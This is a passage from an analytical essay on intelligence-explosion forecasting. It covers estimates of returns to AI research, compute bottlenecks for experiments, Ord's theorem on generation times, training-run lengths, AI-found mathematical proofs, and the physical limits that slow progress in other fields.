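Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values above and below it. One weakness is that Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each area. Chan and colleagues point out that too narrow a definition of the area leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work helped, while too broad a definition includes people who contributed nothing. Either mistake distorts r if the number of people counted grew at a different rate from the number who contributed.

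Ho and Whitfill's estimates for image recognition and language models track how much computation it takes to train a system to a given standard. But the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much computation it takes to use a trained system. Efficiency in training and efficiency in use have probably improved at similar rates, but nobody has checked whether they respond to research in the same way. *Efficiency vs Capability* tries to measure efficiency in use from the falling price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it estimates that this efficiency grew about 3.2-fold a year. The estimate comes from a small set of models over about a year and a half, and its 90% range runs from 1.5-fold to almost sevenfold.

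Other corrections are guesses. Eth and Davidson thought that counting improvements made after the main training run might double r, and counting new abilities might double it again. This raised their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because all the data come from years in which researchers had more and more chips. Each adjustment is larger than the gap between most estimates and 1, so whether r is above 1 depends more on judgement than on the data.

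The models may also fail when growth is very fast. According to Chan and colleagues, economists have tested them on growth of a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would involve growth many times faster.

### Experiments as a bottleneck

The equation with L = CA leaves out the computing power researchers need for experiments. If the number of chips is fixed and the workforce grows a thousandfold, each researcher has a thousandth as much computing power for experiments.

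How much this matters depends on whether thinking and experiments are substitutes or complements. Gas and electric heating are substitutes, since a household with plenty of one can do without the other. Left and right shoes are complements, since extra left shoes are useless without right shoes to match. Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Two inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is 0, as with shoes, the inputs are useless without each other.

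The elasticity changes the condition for acceleration:

- If σ is above 1, plentiful thinking can replace experiments, and the condition is still that r exceeds 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, only part of the growth in labour carries through to research. The condition is then that r multiplied by labour's share of the research effort exceeds 1. If labour counts for a third, r has to be above 3.
- If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of experiments caps the research effort. Progress can accelerate without limit only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances, in which case a fixed team of human researchers could also have set off an explosion.

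Even a strict cap on research effort could be high. If labour and computing power start out equally important, an unlimited number of researchers would raise research effort at most twofold when σ is 0.5, fourfold when it is 0.67, and 32-fold when it is 0.83. A 32-fold increase would still greatly speed up progress for a while, before new ideas became harder to find and progress slowed. Most people in this debate accept that thinking and experiments are complements to some degree, as *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* notes, but they disagree about how strongly.

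Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies can easily replace researchers with chips, they should have responded by using many more chips per researcher. They did, and the resulting estimate of σ was 2.6, which makes the two strong substitutes.

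Their other estimate supports the opposite conclusion. It assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. A company with ten times the chips that also trains models ten times as large can't run any more of these experiments than before. Each one has also become more expensive relative to wages, because models grew faster than chips became cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.1, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

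Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. If the first version were correct, adding the size of the largest models should not, in principle, have changed its estimate, but the estimate changed completely. The first estimate was also sensitive to how they calculated the price of computing power. A different method lowered it from 2.6 to 0.9, just inside the range for complements.

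The most important data, on how much computing power companies use for experiments, are also the weakest. Companies don't publish these figures, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for the same year, in which experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing and final training runs took 10%. Using the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

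### Ways around the bottleneck

Epoch AI argued that if experiments and insight are complements, faster software progress could last only until computing power ran short. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson disputed how soon that would happen, and his report with Eth lists several ways around the problem.

More efficient algorithms let researchers run the same experiment with less compute. If researchers could train a system like GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. But this helps only if experiments of a given size remain informative. If a company uses the same algorithms to train a more capable frontier model on all its chips, a test at frontier scale still takes all of them.

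Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. In Whitfill and Wu's model, extrapolating from small experiments helps a company at any given moment, but it removes the bottleneck only if AI researchers keep getting better at it. They might, since they would have far more time to design each experiment, check it for bugs and stop it once the answer was clear. Some work, such as improving prompts or the software around a model, needs few large experiments.

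The best evidence against a hard limit is historical. A commenter on Davidson's post pointed out that the computing power available for experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while the labour devoted to frontier AI had grown by three or four. If the two were strong complements, the shortage of labour relative to computing power should have nearly halted progress at some point. The commenter also imagined a company with today's staff whose only computer is a man with an abacus. The formula with a fourfold cap would have the absurd implication that modern chips could make this company's progress only about four times as fast.

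Davidson found this convincing and concluded that, for computing power in general, the cap should be about 30-fold or higher. He thought it was a weaker reply to the version based on near-frontier experiments. He had noted in an earlier comment that companies can't run more of these experiments than they used to, because their models have grown along with their chips.

But algorithmic progress has stayed roughly steady. If near-frontier experiments had always been a hard limit, it should have slowed as ideas got harder to find. Either the limit is softer than Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests, or larger training runs kept making new ideas useful. Whitfill has suggested that the elasticity could also change, starting above 1 and later falling below it, in which case progress would accelerate for a time and then fizzle out.

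### Where algorithmic progress has come from

There is good evidence that larger training runs made new ideas useful. In *Efficiency vs Capability*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) trained older model designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the differences to frontier scale. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations that help more at larger scale contributed a factor of 2,700, while gains that don't depend on scale contributed a factor of only about 2.6.

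This makes a large difference to r. If the number of researchers grew about 2.4-fold a year, as staff numbers at leading companies recently have, the scale-independent gains alone imply an r of about 0.1, close to Naam's pessimistic estimate. The other three measures of efficiency in *Efficiency vs Capability* imply an r between 1.1 and 1.4. Cunningham and colleagues describe a smaller contrast in their summary of Gundlach's work, with gains of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. The small-scale figure would put r at around 0.5.

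Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show how a lack of computing power could stop AI progress from feeding on itself. The usual assumption is that a model's capability depends on the quality of its algorithms multiplied by the computing power used to train it. With 10 units of each, capability is 100, and raising the algorithms to 1,000 raises capability to 10,000. Suppose instead that algorithms help only as far as there is computing power to exploit them, so that anything above 10 is wasted. Capability then stays at 100 however much AI researchers improve the algorithms. The two assumptions fit the data equally well while algorithms and computing power grow together, and their predictions differ only when the supply of chips stops growing.

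However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to have the chips for them. A company had little reason to spend years perfecting methods for a fixed number of chips when it would soon have ten times as many. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would look for different improvements, as university groups with small budgets already do. Past data can't show how many such improvements exist, because few people have looked for them.

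Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress also comes from better data. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most of it does. Companies can filter the text of the internet properly only once, but they can keep making new practice tasks for their models, and AI could help design them. This kind of progress doesn't necessarily need larger training runs, although creating and testing the tasks also takes computing power.

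The most recent evidence comes from Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, who wrote in his December 2026 statement on measuring model capabilities that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated the figure. If outsiders credited too much of the progress to computing power and too little to algorithms, their estimates of r may be too low. Large gains without enormous training runs also count against the extreme case in which better algorithms are useless without more chips.

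But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company can train its final models cheaply after spending far more on the experiments that showed how to do it. His statement therefore does more to weaken the objection that progress needs ever larger training runs than the objection that it needs ever more experiments.

### Two tests from 2026

Most estimates of r apply to a future in which AI does all the research. Two economic models from the autumn of 2026 address whether the loop is strong enough while people still do part of that research.

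*Efficiency vs Capability* models improvements in efficiency and in capability, with the slower of the two setting the pace. Each has its own return, similar to r, and both returns must exceed 1 for AI progress to feed on itself. At the paper's best guesses, the return for efficiency is 1.07, barely above that threshold.

For capability, the paper uses METR's time horizon, which had doubled every 131 days since 2023. It attributes just under half of that growth to software. It then uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work still done by people. This gives a return of 3.45, well above 1. The figure depends on the assumption that real research resembles the test tasks, and Naam found that the horizon in OpenAI's internal data had recently grown much more slowly than the benchmarks suggest.

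When the paper varied all its inputs within plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. This figure can't be read as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges come from a few noisy studies and the model leaves out computing power for experiments. The more useful result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of cases. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

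Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the loop already sustains itself. They multiply three quantities: how much research improves algorithms, how much algorithmic gains improve models, and how much model gains increase research effort. The loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. They take the first quantity to be about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. For the second, they use data on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise with computing power. Given these estimates, each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15% for the loop to sustain itself.

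To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If AI barely helped researchers at the start and made them four times as productive by the end, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. That is below the threshold, even though the fourfold figure is probably too high. Meeting the threshold would have required AI to make them more than nine times as productive over those 16 points.

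The 9% is an average over a period in which AI's contribution was growing quickly, so the latest points were probably worth more. Cotra later estimated that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, but that estimate applies to newer models, which need a larger gain to cross the threshold if they also score more points. Research effort also rises by less than researchers' productivity if the supply of experiments doesn't keep up. The loop may be getting close to the threshold, but the public data don't show that it has crossed it.

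Crossing the threshold might also speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times as efficient would reduce the total computing power needed by just under half. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR experiment that found a similar pattern of quick gains followed by a plateau. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human enthusiasts also compete. The agents found the first improvements much more cheaply than people could, but their progress had roughly stopped by the time they had spent a few thousand dollars per run, while people's returns fell much more slowly.

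An economic feedback loop could make up for a software loop that is too weak to sustain acceleration alone. More capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips for training and experiments. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the strengths of these loops add up, so a software loop with a strength of 0.7 and an economic loop with a strength of 0.4 would together sustain an acceleration that neither could alone. However, adding chips in large numbers takes years, so this acceleration would be slower than one driven by software.

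AI companies could resolve much of the disagreement with data they already have or could easily collect. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and seeing how much progress each team makes. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that varies the amount of AI labour, or simply asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. They also want companies to publish how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. They found no public data on the last of these.

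## How short one round of improvement can become

Real improvement comes in rounds, but the growth equations treat it as continuous, as if every gain in ability immediately sped up the search for the next. In his August 2026 analysis, Ord argues that for the most explosive kinds of growth, the length of a round, called the generation time, matters more than the size of each gain.

His everyday comparison is a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time it takes to cross the gap. These steps are so short that a continuous equation describes the howl well enough, but steps matter much more when a round of improvement lasts months.

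### Infinitely many rounds in a finite time

Ord's theorem states when growth in rounds has a singularity, meaning that it reaches infinity at a finite date. It does so if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

- **The Zeno condition.** The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total. (The name comes from the Greek philosopher Zeno, whose runner has to cover infinitely many ever-shorter distances.)
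- **The boundlessness condition.** The gains from all the rounds add up to more than any finite number.

If T_n is the length of the nth round and ΔA_n is the ability that round adds, ΣT_n must converge and ΣΔA_n must diverge to infinity.

If the Zeno condition fails, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so ability is still finite on that date. If the boundlessness condition fails, ability never exceeds some ceiling. If both hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a finite date, and by then ability has passed every finite level.

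Infinitely many rounds can take infinitely long even if each is shorter than the last. If rounds take a year, then half a year, then a third of a year, and so on, the total passes ten years after about 12,400 rounds and keeps rising without limit. But if the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly less, infinitely many rounds fit into about 101 years.

Ord uses these two schedules to show that huge gains can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. If each round on the 1/n schedule multiplies ability A by 2^A, ability rises from 1 to 2, 8 and 2,048, and has 620 digits after the fourth round, but it never becomes infinite. If the nth round on the 1/n^1.01 schedule adds just 1/n, ability rises by only about 14 in the first million rounds, yet it becomes infinite in a finite time.

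The example also shows the limits of the theorem. The growth without a singularity would pass any level that matters in just over two years, while the singular growth would take over 13 years to gain those 14 units. Ord accepts that a classification based on infinity may not apply neatly to a finite world. The useful questions for forecasting a real take-off are how short rounds can get and how soon.

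### Generation time and doubling time

Forecasters usually track the doubling time, which combines the length of a round with how much it achieves:

doubling time = generation time ÷ number of doublings per round

A one-second round that doubles ability and a two-second round that quadruples it have the same doubling time. Suppose instead that every round takes six months, and that successive rounds multiply ability by 2, 4, 8 and 16. The doubling time falls from six months to three, then two, then one and a half, and keeps falling towards zero. Growth is super-exponential, but a singularity is impossible because only four rounds fit into two years.

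The equation dA/dt = kA^p hides this distinction because any exponent above 1 produces a singularity, whereas no exponent does if rounds have a fixed length. Ord therefore warns against treating rising growth rates as the sign of a singularity. If ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, it would grow about 310-fold in a year but would not reach infinity on any date.

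The test for a singularity also avoids part of the problem of scale, because if a quantity grows without limit as some date approaches, so does its logarithm.

### Three versions of a six-month round

Suppose every round doubles ability and the first takes six months. In one version, all later rounds also take six months. In a second, each round takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's halving series. In the third, the length of each round halves until it reaches a minimum of one month.

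| Time since the start | Constant rounds | Halving rounds | Halving to a one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 9 months | 2 times | 4 times | 4 times |
| 11 months | 2 times | 8 times | 8 times |
| 12 months | 4 times | infinite | 16 times |
| 18 months | 8 times | – | 1,024 times |
| 24 months | 16 times | – | 65,536 times |

The halving rounds take 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months and so on, which adds up to 12 months. The thirteenth lasts about an hour, and all the rounds after it fit into one more hour. With the one-month minimum, the first three rounds still take ten and a half months, and ability then doubles every month.

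The two versions are identical until that point, so no measurement of past progress could tell them apart. Ord concludes more generally that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, data from a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity. Knowing what prevents rounds from getting shorter would help more than another year of benchmark scores.

A minimum length still allows a dramatic take-off. Monthly doublings multiply ability about 4,000-fold a year, compared with fourfold for six-month rounds.

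### From human speed to machine speed to a plateau

Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds can get arbitrarily close to zero length, and considers a path like the version with a minimum quite plausible. It has four phases:

1. People do the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter. The growth rate itself rises, so growth is super-exponential.
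3. The rounds reach their minimum length. If each still improves ability by the same proportion, growth is exponential again, but at a machine pace.
4. Ability approaches a limit, and the curve flattens into a plateau.

In the worked example, the machine-paced phase starts after ten and a half months. How long it lasts depends on how much improvement is possible. Davidson and Houlden guessed that software could still improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten. If monthly doublings continued up to that limit, progress would plateau after a little over two years at the low end and about five years at the high end.

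The plateau could be well below the best intelligence that physics allows. Ord suggests that neural networks might fall short of the best possible algorithms, or that training data might lack knowledge that people never put into words. A weakness in the AI that starts the process might also hold back its successors. But he doesn't think such limits make recursive self-improvement safe. Even a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would bring a decade of human-paced progress every year.

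### How long rounds take now

AI can improve AI through several loops at once. Ord gives the durations for scaffolds, full training and lithography, and the other two are rough figures:

| What changes in each round | Typical length of a round |
|---|---|
| The scaffold around a model | Seconds to write, longer to test |
| A finished model, through fine-tuning | Hours to weeks |
| A model trained from scratch | Months |
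| Chip designs for existing factories | A year or more |
| Chip-making technology, such as a successor to today's most advanced lithography | Decades |

Full training consists mainly of pretraining (learning to predict text) and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates from 38 large language models released after 2020 that the time frontier systems spend in training grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. This part of the round was therefore getting longer, whereas a singularity would require rounds to get shorter.

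Epoch AI expects the trend to end at about nine months, probably around 2027, because a long run commits a company to old methods. A rival that starts later can use better algorithms and cheaper chips. In a simple version of this argument, a run of T years that has to finish by a fixed date achieves an amount of effective training proportional to

T × e^(−gT)

where g is the combined growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and computing power per dollar. This is greatest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI's figures are threefold a year for algorithms and 1.35-fold for hardware, which make g about 1.4 and the longest sensible run 8.6 months. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as the newer estimate suggests, it falls to less than six.

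Anthropic's runs may already be much shorter. Kaplan's figure for most of the company's 2026 models is under 10^26 operations. A run of that size would take less than twelve days on 100,000 chips if each performed 10^15 useful operations a second, about what a recent AI chip can manage. Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter there points out that the largest models could still have used more. Anthropic may also use fewer chips, which would lengthen its runs, and reinforcement learning can take longer than this rough estimate because the model has to finish practice tasks before it can learn from them.

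The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), counted eight flagship models from Anthropic and six from OpenAI between the start of the year and 22 September, a combined average of one every 19 days. Anthropic's average interval between releases fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 in the second. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, responded to a chart of such releases by predicting one a day by early 2027.

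Release intervals are a poor measure of how long each generation of models takes to develop, because a company can train several models at once, release them in different sizes, or fine-tune the same base model more than once. Within Anthropic's Opus line, the interval hardly changed, from 57 days between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 to 60 days between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

A round also includes the research that comes before training. An Anthropic researcher interviewed in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* says experimental results go to the people who plan the big runs, to reduce their uncertainty before they commit the chips. Epoch AI analyzed stock market filings by two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs used only a minority of their research computing. A company that cut its final run from a month to a day would still have to do most of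 its experiments.

The most important figure for the theorem is the time from when a model first does useful AI research to when a successor that incorporates that research starts doing its own. No leading company publishes this figure. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

### The training-time objection

Eth and Davidson respond to the objection that training takes months mainly by arguing that efficiency gains can shorten training runs. They also expect companies to want shorter runs as progress speeds up, because a model that takes months to train would be out of date before it was ready.

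Epoch AI's reasoning supports them on this point. If the best length for a training run is T = 1/g, where g is the growth rate of efficiency, then it is about 1.4 times as long as efficiency takes to double. Runs longer than about six weeks would be wasteful if efficiency doubled every month, as would runs longer than a day and a half if it doubled every day. This shows how short companies would want runs to be, but not whether such short runs are technically possible.

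Davidson calculated the delay from retraining in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he presents as a rough research note. His central estimate is that, without retraining, software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, a company must also halve its training time to double the pace of the whole round. It can do this by using one more doubling to train the same model with half the computing power. It then needs six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough without retraining, the company needs two, and retraining has a much larger effect.

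This assumes that training runs have been getting shorter all along. Davidson also modelled a case in which AI takes over the research suddenly, while training still takes 100 days. Half the chips look for better algorithms and the other half keep retraining the model. The table shows how many months pass before software in the model becomes infinite:

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
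|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | not given | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The lower rows also assume that software improves faster at the start. Davidson concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely if the first automated researchers take three months to train, but much more plausible if training runs have already shrunk to a month or less. The estimate of twelve days for a run of 10^26 operations therefore weakens the objection, if the models that first automate research take no more operations than that to train.

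Training adjusts an AI's weights in a long series of steps, each starting from the result of the last, but in the model training can keep getting faster forever. Davidson notes that retraining could slow an explosion much more if companies can't do enough of this work in parallel. Eth and Davidson also accept that the returns to research might not stay high if every run had to be shorter than the one before. Their reply still seems right for a take-off that lasts a year or so, but it is much weaker for one that lasts days, because the runs would have to be far shorter than any that companies have tried at the frontier.

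### Whether the quick loops are enough

A company could avoid the delay by improving its systems without retraining them. Better scaffolds, prompts and fine-tuning can make a finished model more useful, and more efficient code lets the same chips run more copies. Davidson's model leaves out these gains, and he says they could allow a very fast take-off if they were large enough.

Eth and Davidson cite research in which individual improvements of this kind often helped a model as much as using five times the training computation would have, and occasionally as much as using about a hundred times, at least in particular areas. But even a hundredfold gain is fewer than seven doublings, so if AI found one doubling a day, it would use up the gain in a week.

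Quick loops therefore do well on the Zeno condition but badly on the boundlessness condition. Ord expects the gains from scaffolds alone to run out because a scaffold is only a small part of what makes AI good at research. METR's agents reached a similar plateau when they tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Full retraining does better on boundlessness because it can change nearly everything about a model, but each round takes much longer.

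The two kinds of loop can also work together. Each newly trained model gives the quick loops something new to improve, so progress might come in a burst after every training run and then slow until the next one. These bursts would make each generation more useful, but the speed of progress over several generations would still depend on the training runs.

Recent models have another way to improve without retraining. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) describes models that keep getting better as they use more computing power on a task, even well beyond the most they used on any one task in training. Tillman expects better memory management and teamwork between agents to extend this further. Using more computing power per task could give a company next year's performance today on its most important research questions. However, if each question takes a hundred times the computing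 power, the same chips can work on only a hundredth as many questions at once. The method therefore helps most where a few hard questions are holding up the rest of the research.

More radically, AI might learn to edit a model's weights directly, or to design a capable system without training it. Eth and Davidson mention both possibilities, and AI researchers who were short of time would have a strong reason to look for them. Either might allow deep changes in short rounds. But nobody has yet shown that an AI can improve its general ability this way over many successive rounds, so forecasts of a take-off in days depend on a technique that someone still has to invent.

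### What rounds of a few hours would require

Training would have to become very fast or stop being part of each round. Cutting a 100-day run to one hour takes a 2,400-fold gain in training efficiency, or about 11 doublings, all used to make training faster rather than to make the model more capable. Starting from a twelve-day run, it takes about eight doublings. Davidson and Houlden's guess about the limits of software allows for gains of that size. Reinforcement learning might be harder to speed up. If a practice task takes an hour and the model needs a thousand successive updates, each based on new attempts, training lasts about six weeks however many copies practise in parallel. Faster chips would shorten the model's thinking time in each attempt, but not the time spent waiting for programs and experiments to run.

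The gains would also have to keep coming. They could be small, since improving software by 1% every hour would double it in about three days. But AI would have to find another 1% each hour without retraining to open up new possibilities. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on recursive self-improvement, warns that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily make the next generation quicker, and that checking improvements may require more resources over time.

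People would also have to stop taking part in each round. If someone approved each new version once a day, no round could take less than a day. The AI would then need its own reliable way to tell a real improvement from a lucky result. If the current version passes half of its test tasks and a new one passes 51%, the AI would have to run about 20,000 tasks with each version to be reasonably sure that the new one is better. Many copies could take these tests at the same time, but the round would still last at least as long as the longest task. A test of short coding problems might take minutes, but a test of research projects that take even a fast machine a week would take at least a week.

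## Whether other technology can keep pace with AI research

Most AI research happens on computers, so a better training method can go into the next model as soon as someone has tested it. A better battery or drug also has to be made, physically tested and accepted by the people who might use it. Progress in AI could therefore become machine-paced years before progress in most other technology. Mathematics is the best example of research without those physical steps, because a computer can check a proof.

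### Mathematics in days

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents proved in about 88 hours that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents. If all of them worked throughout, they worked a total of 880,000 hours, or about 440 human working years.

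However, people steered the search. They moved agents onto Navier-Stokes after nearly 100 other agents had solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. They also had groups share their most useful findings. According to Scientific American, the final proof used a method similar to one that mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge were already using. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about their progress and adopted their method, which OpenAI denied. Either way, the 88-hour figure excludes the decades of human mathematics that the agents could draw on.

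Another proof settled the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open for about 18 years. The result implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the start-up's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of its run. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) thinks people would very likely have found a proof too, with some more years. If so, the system did in days what would have taken people years longer, but the proof wasn't beyond human ability.

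The most direct comparison with human speed comes from Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had £1 million and five years to translate a large part of a modern proof into Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, translated a complete proof in 11 days. Five years is about 166 times as long, but the two projects had different aims. Buzzard explains in *FLT* (2026), on the blog Xena, that he had also promised to extend Lean's shared library and write a document to help people explore the modern proof. Claude's version follows an older proof and runs to more than 13 million lines. Buzzard also wonders whether Anthropic spent more than his £1 million.

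The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old question about prime numbers, took longer and involved a person throughout. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's timeline, which starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, chose the setting in which two ideas might combine, and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

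Alpöge announced the result without a written paper. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof took up more than 250,000 pages. Reading it at 100 pages a day would take almost seven years. Finding proofs may now be machine-paced while understanding them remains human-paced. The delay isn't always so long, since four theorists had prepared a shorter exposition for other experts within days of the Aaronson-Ambainis announcement.

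### Questions worth asking

In August 2026, shortly before these results, Ord's *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* argued that proof is only one part of mathematics, and that someone also has to find the right questions. There are more possible statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe, so even a machine that could prove any of them in a microsecond would practically never reach an interesting one by working through the list.

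Ord thinks the most important work is opening new fields. Someone could have explained the basic ideas of curved and higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, with drawings in the sand, but nobody thought of them for another two thousand years, even though they required no slow experiments. Ord allows that AI might learn to do this kind of work too, and very quickly.

People chose the question in all four cases above, so his objection still stands, and a year of machine mathematics might produce a century's worth of theorems without a century's worth of new ideas. The objection matters less for AI research if Patel is right that developers already know what they want to improve.

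### One step that cannot go faster

In most other fields, a researcher who thinks faster still has to wait. Human cells in a dish take about a day to divide. A trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years. Fresh concrete takes about four weeks to reach its standard strength, and a chip factory takes years to build. Regulatory approval and customer adoption then take more time.

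Suppose a project lasts ten years and the team spends two of them waiting for a trial. If AI did everything else instantly, the project would still take two years, so it could go at most five times as fast. More generally, if a share f of the time is fixed and the rest goes s times as fast:

speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

| Share of the time that is fixed | Everything else 10 times as fast | Everything else 100 times as fast | Everything else instant |
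|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

With a fifth of the time fixed, going from 10 times to 100 times as fast elsewhere adds little.

Covid vaccines, which took days to design, show how this limit can move. The US regulator authorised Moderna's in December 2020, eleven months after the virus's genome became public. The fastest vaccine before Covid, for mumps, had taken about four years. Developers overlapped stages that usually follow one another, and manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Money, caution and habit had accounted for much of the development time that seemed fixed.

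### Ways around a slow step

Simulation can replace some experiments. AlphaFold 2 can predict the shapes of many proteins in minutes or hours, while determining one protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Simulation works where researchers already have good theories or a lot of data. Nobody can yet simulate a whole human body well enough to replace a drug trial, and a better simulation would need measurements from living people, which take time to collect.

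Experiments can also run side by side. If a problem takes ten yes-or-no experiments to solve, with each result determining the next test, and each experiment takes a month, the work takes ten months. A laboratory could get the answer in one month by running every experiment it might need at once, but it would have to run 1,023 (1 + 2 + 4 and so on, up to 512). It would finish ten times as fast at about a hundred times the cost. AI could plan and analyse all those experiments, but someone would still have to supply the equipment and materials.

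Running processes in parallel does not shorten any one of them. Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine trial had about 44,000 volunteers, and its final analysis came after 170 of them had caught Covid. With twice as many volunteers, those 170 cases would have come in roughly half the time. But each volunteer had to wait three weeks between doses, and the regulator wanted at least half of them to have two months of safety monitoring after the second. The trial therefore could not have taken much less than three months, however many volunteers it had.

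Choosing experiments better may help more, at least in medicine. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI could pick candidates so well that half succeeded, the same number of trials would produce five times as many successful drugs, even if no trial got shorter.

The limit in the table applies to how long one project takes, so a field can still speed up by running more projects or choosing better ones. Suppose every new drug needs six years of testing, and starting next year AI produces a hundred times as many good candidates. If there are enough clinics and volunteers to test them all, little will change for six years, and then new drugs will arrive at a hundred times the old rate. The delay matters most when each advance depends on the last, because the field then has to wait six years for each one.

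### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in under a decade. They base this on growth rates, estimating that the total amount of thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. This difference hardly matters while AI's share is tiny, but once that share rivals the human one, the combined total's growth rate jumps to near AI's.

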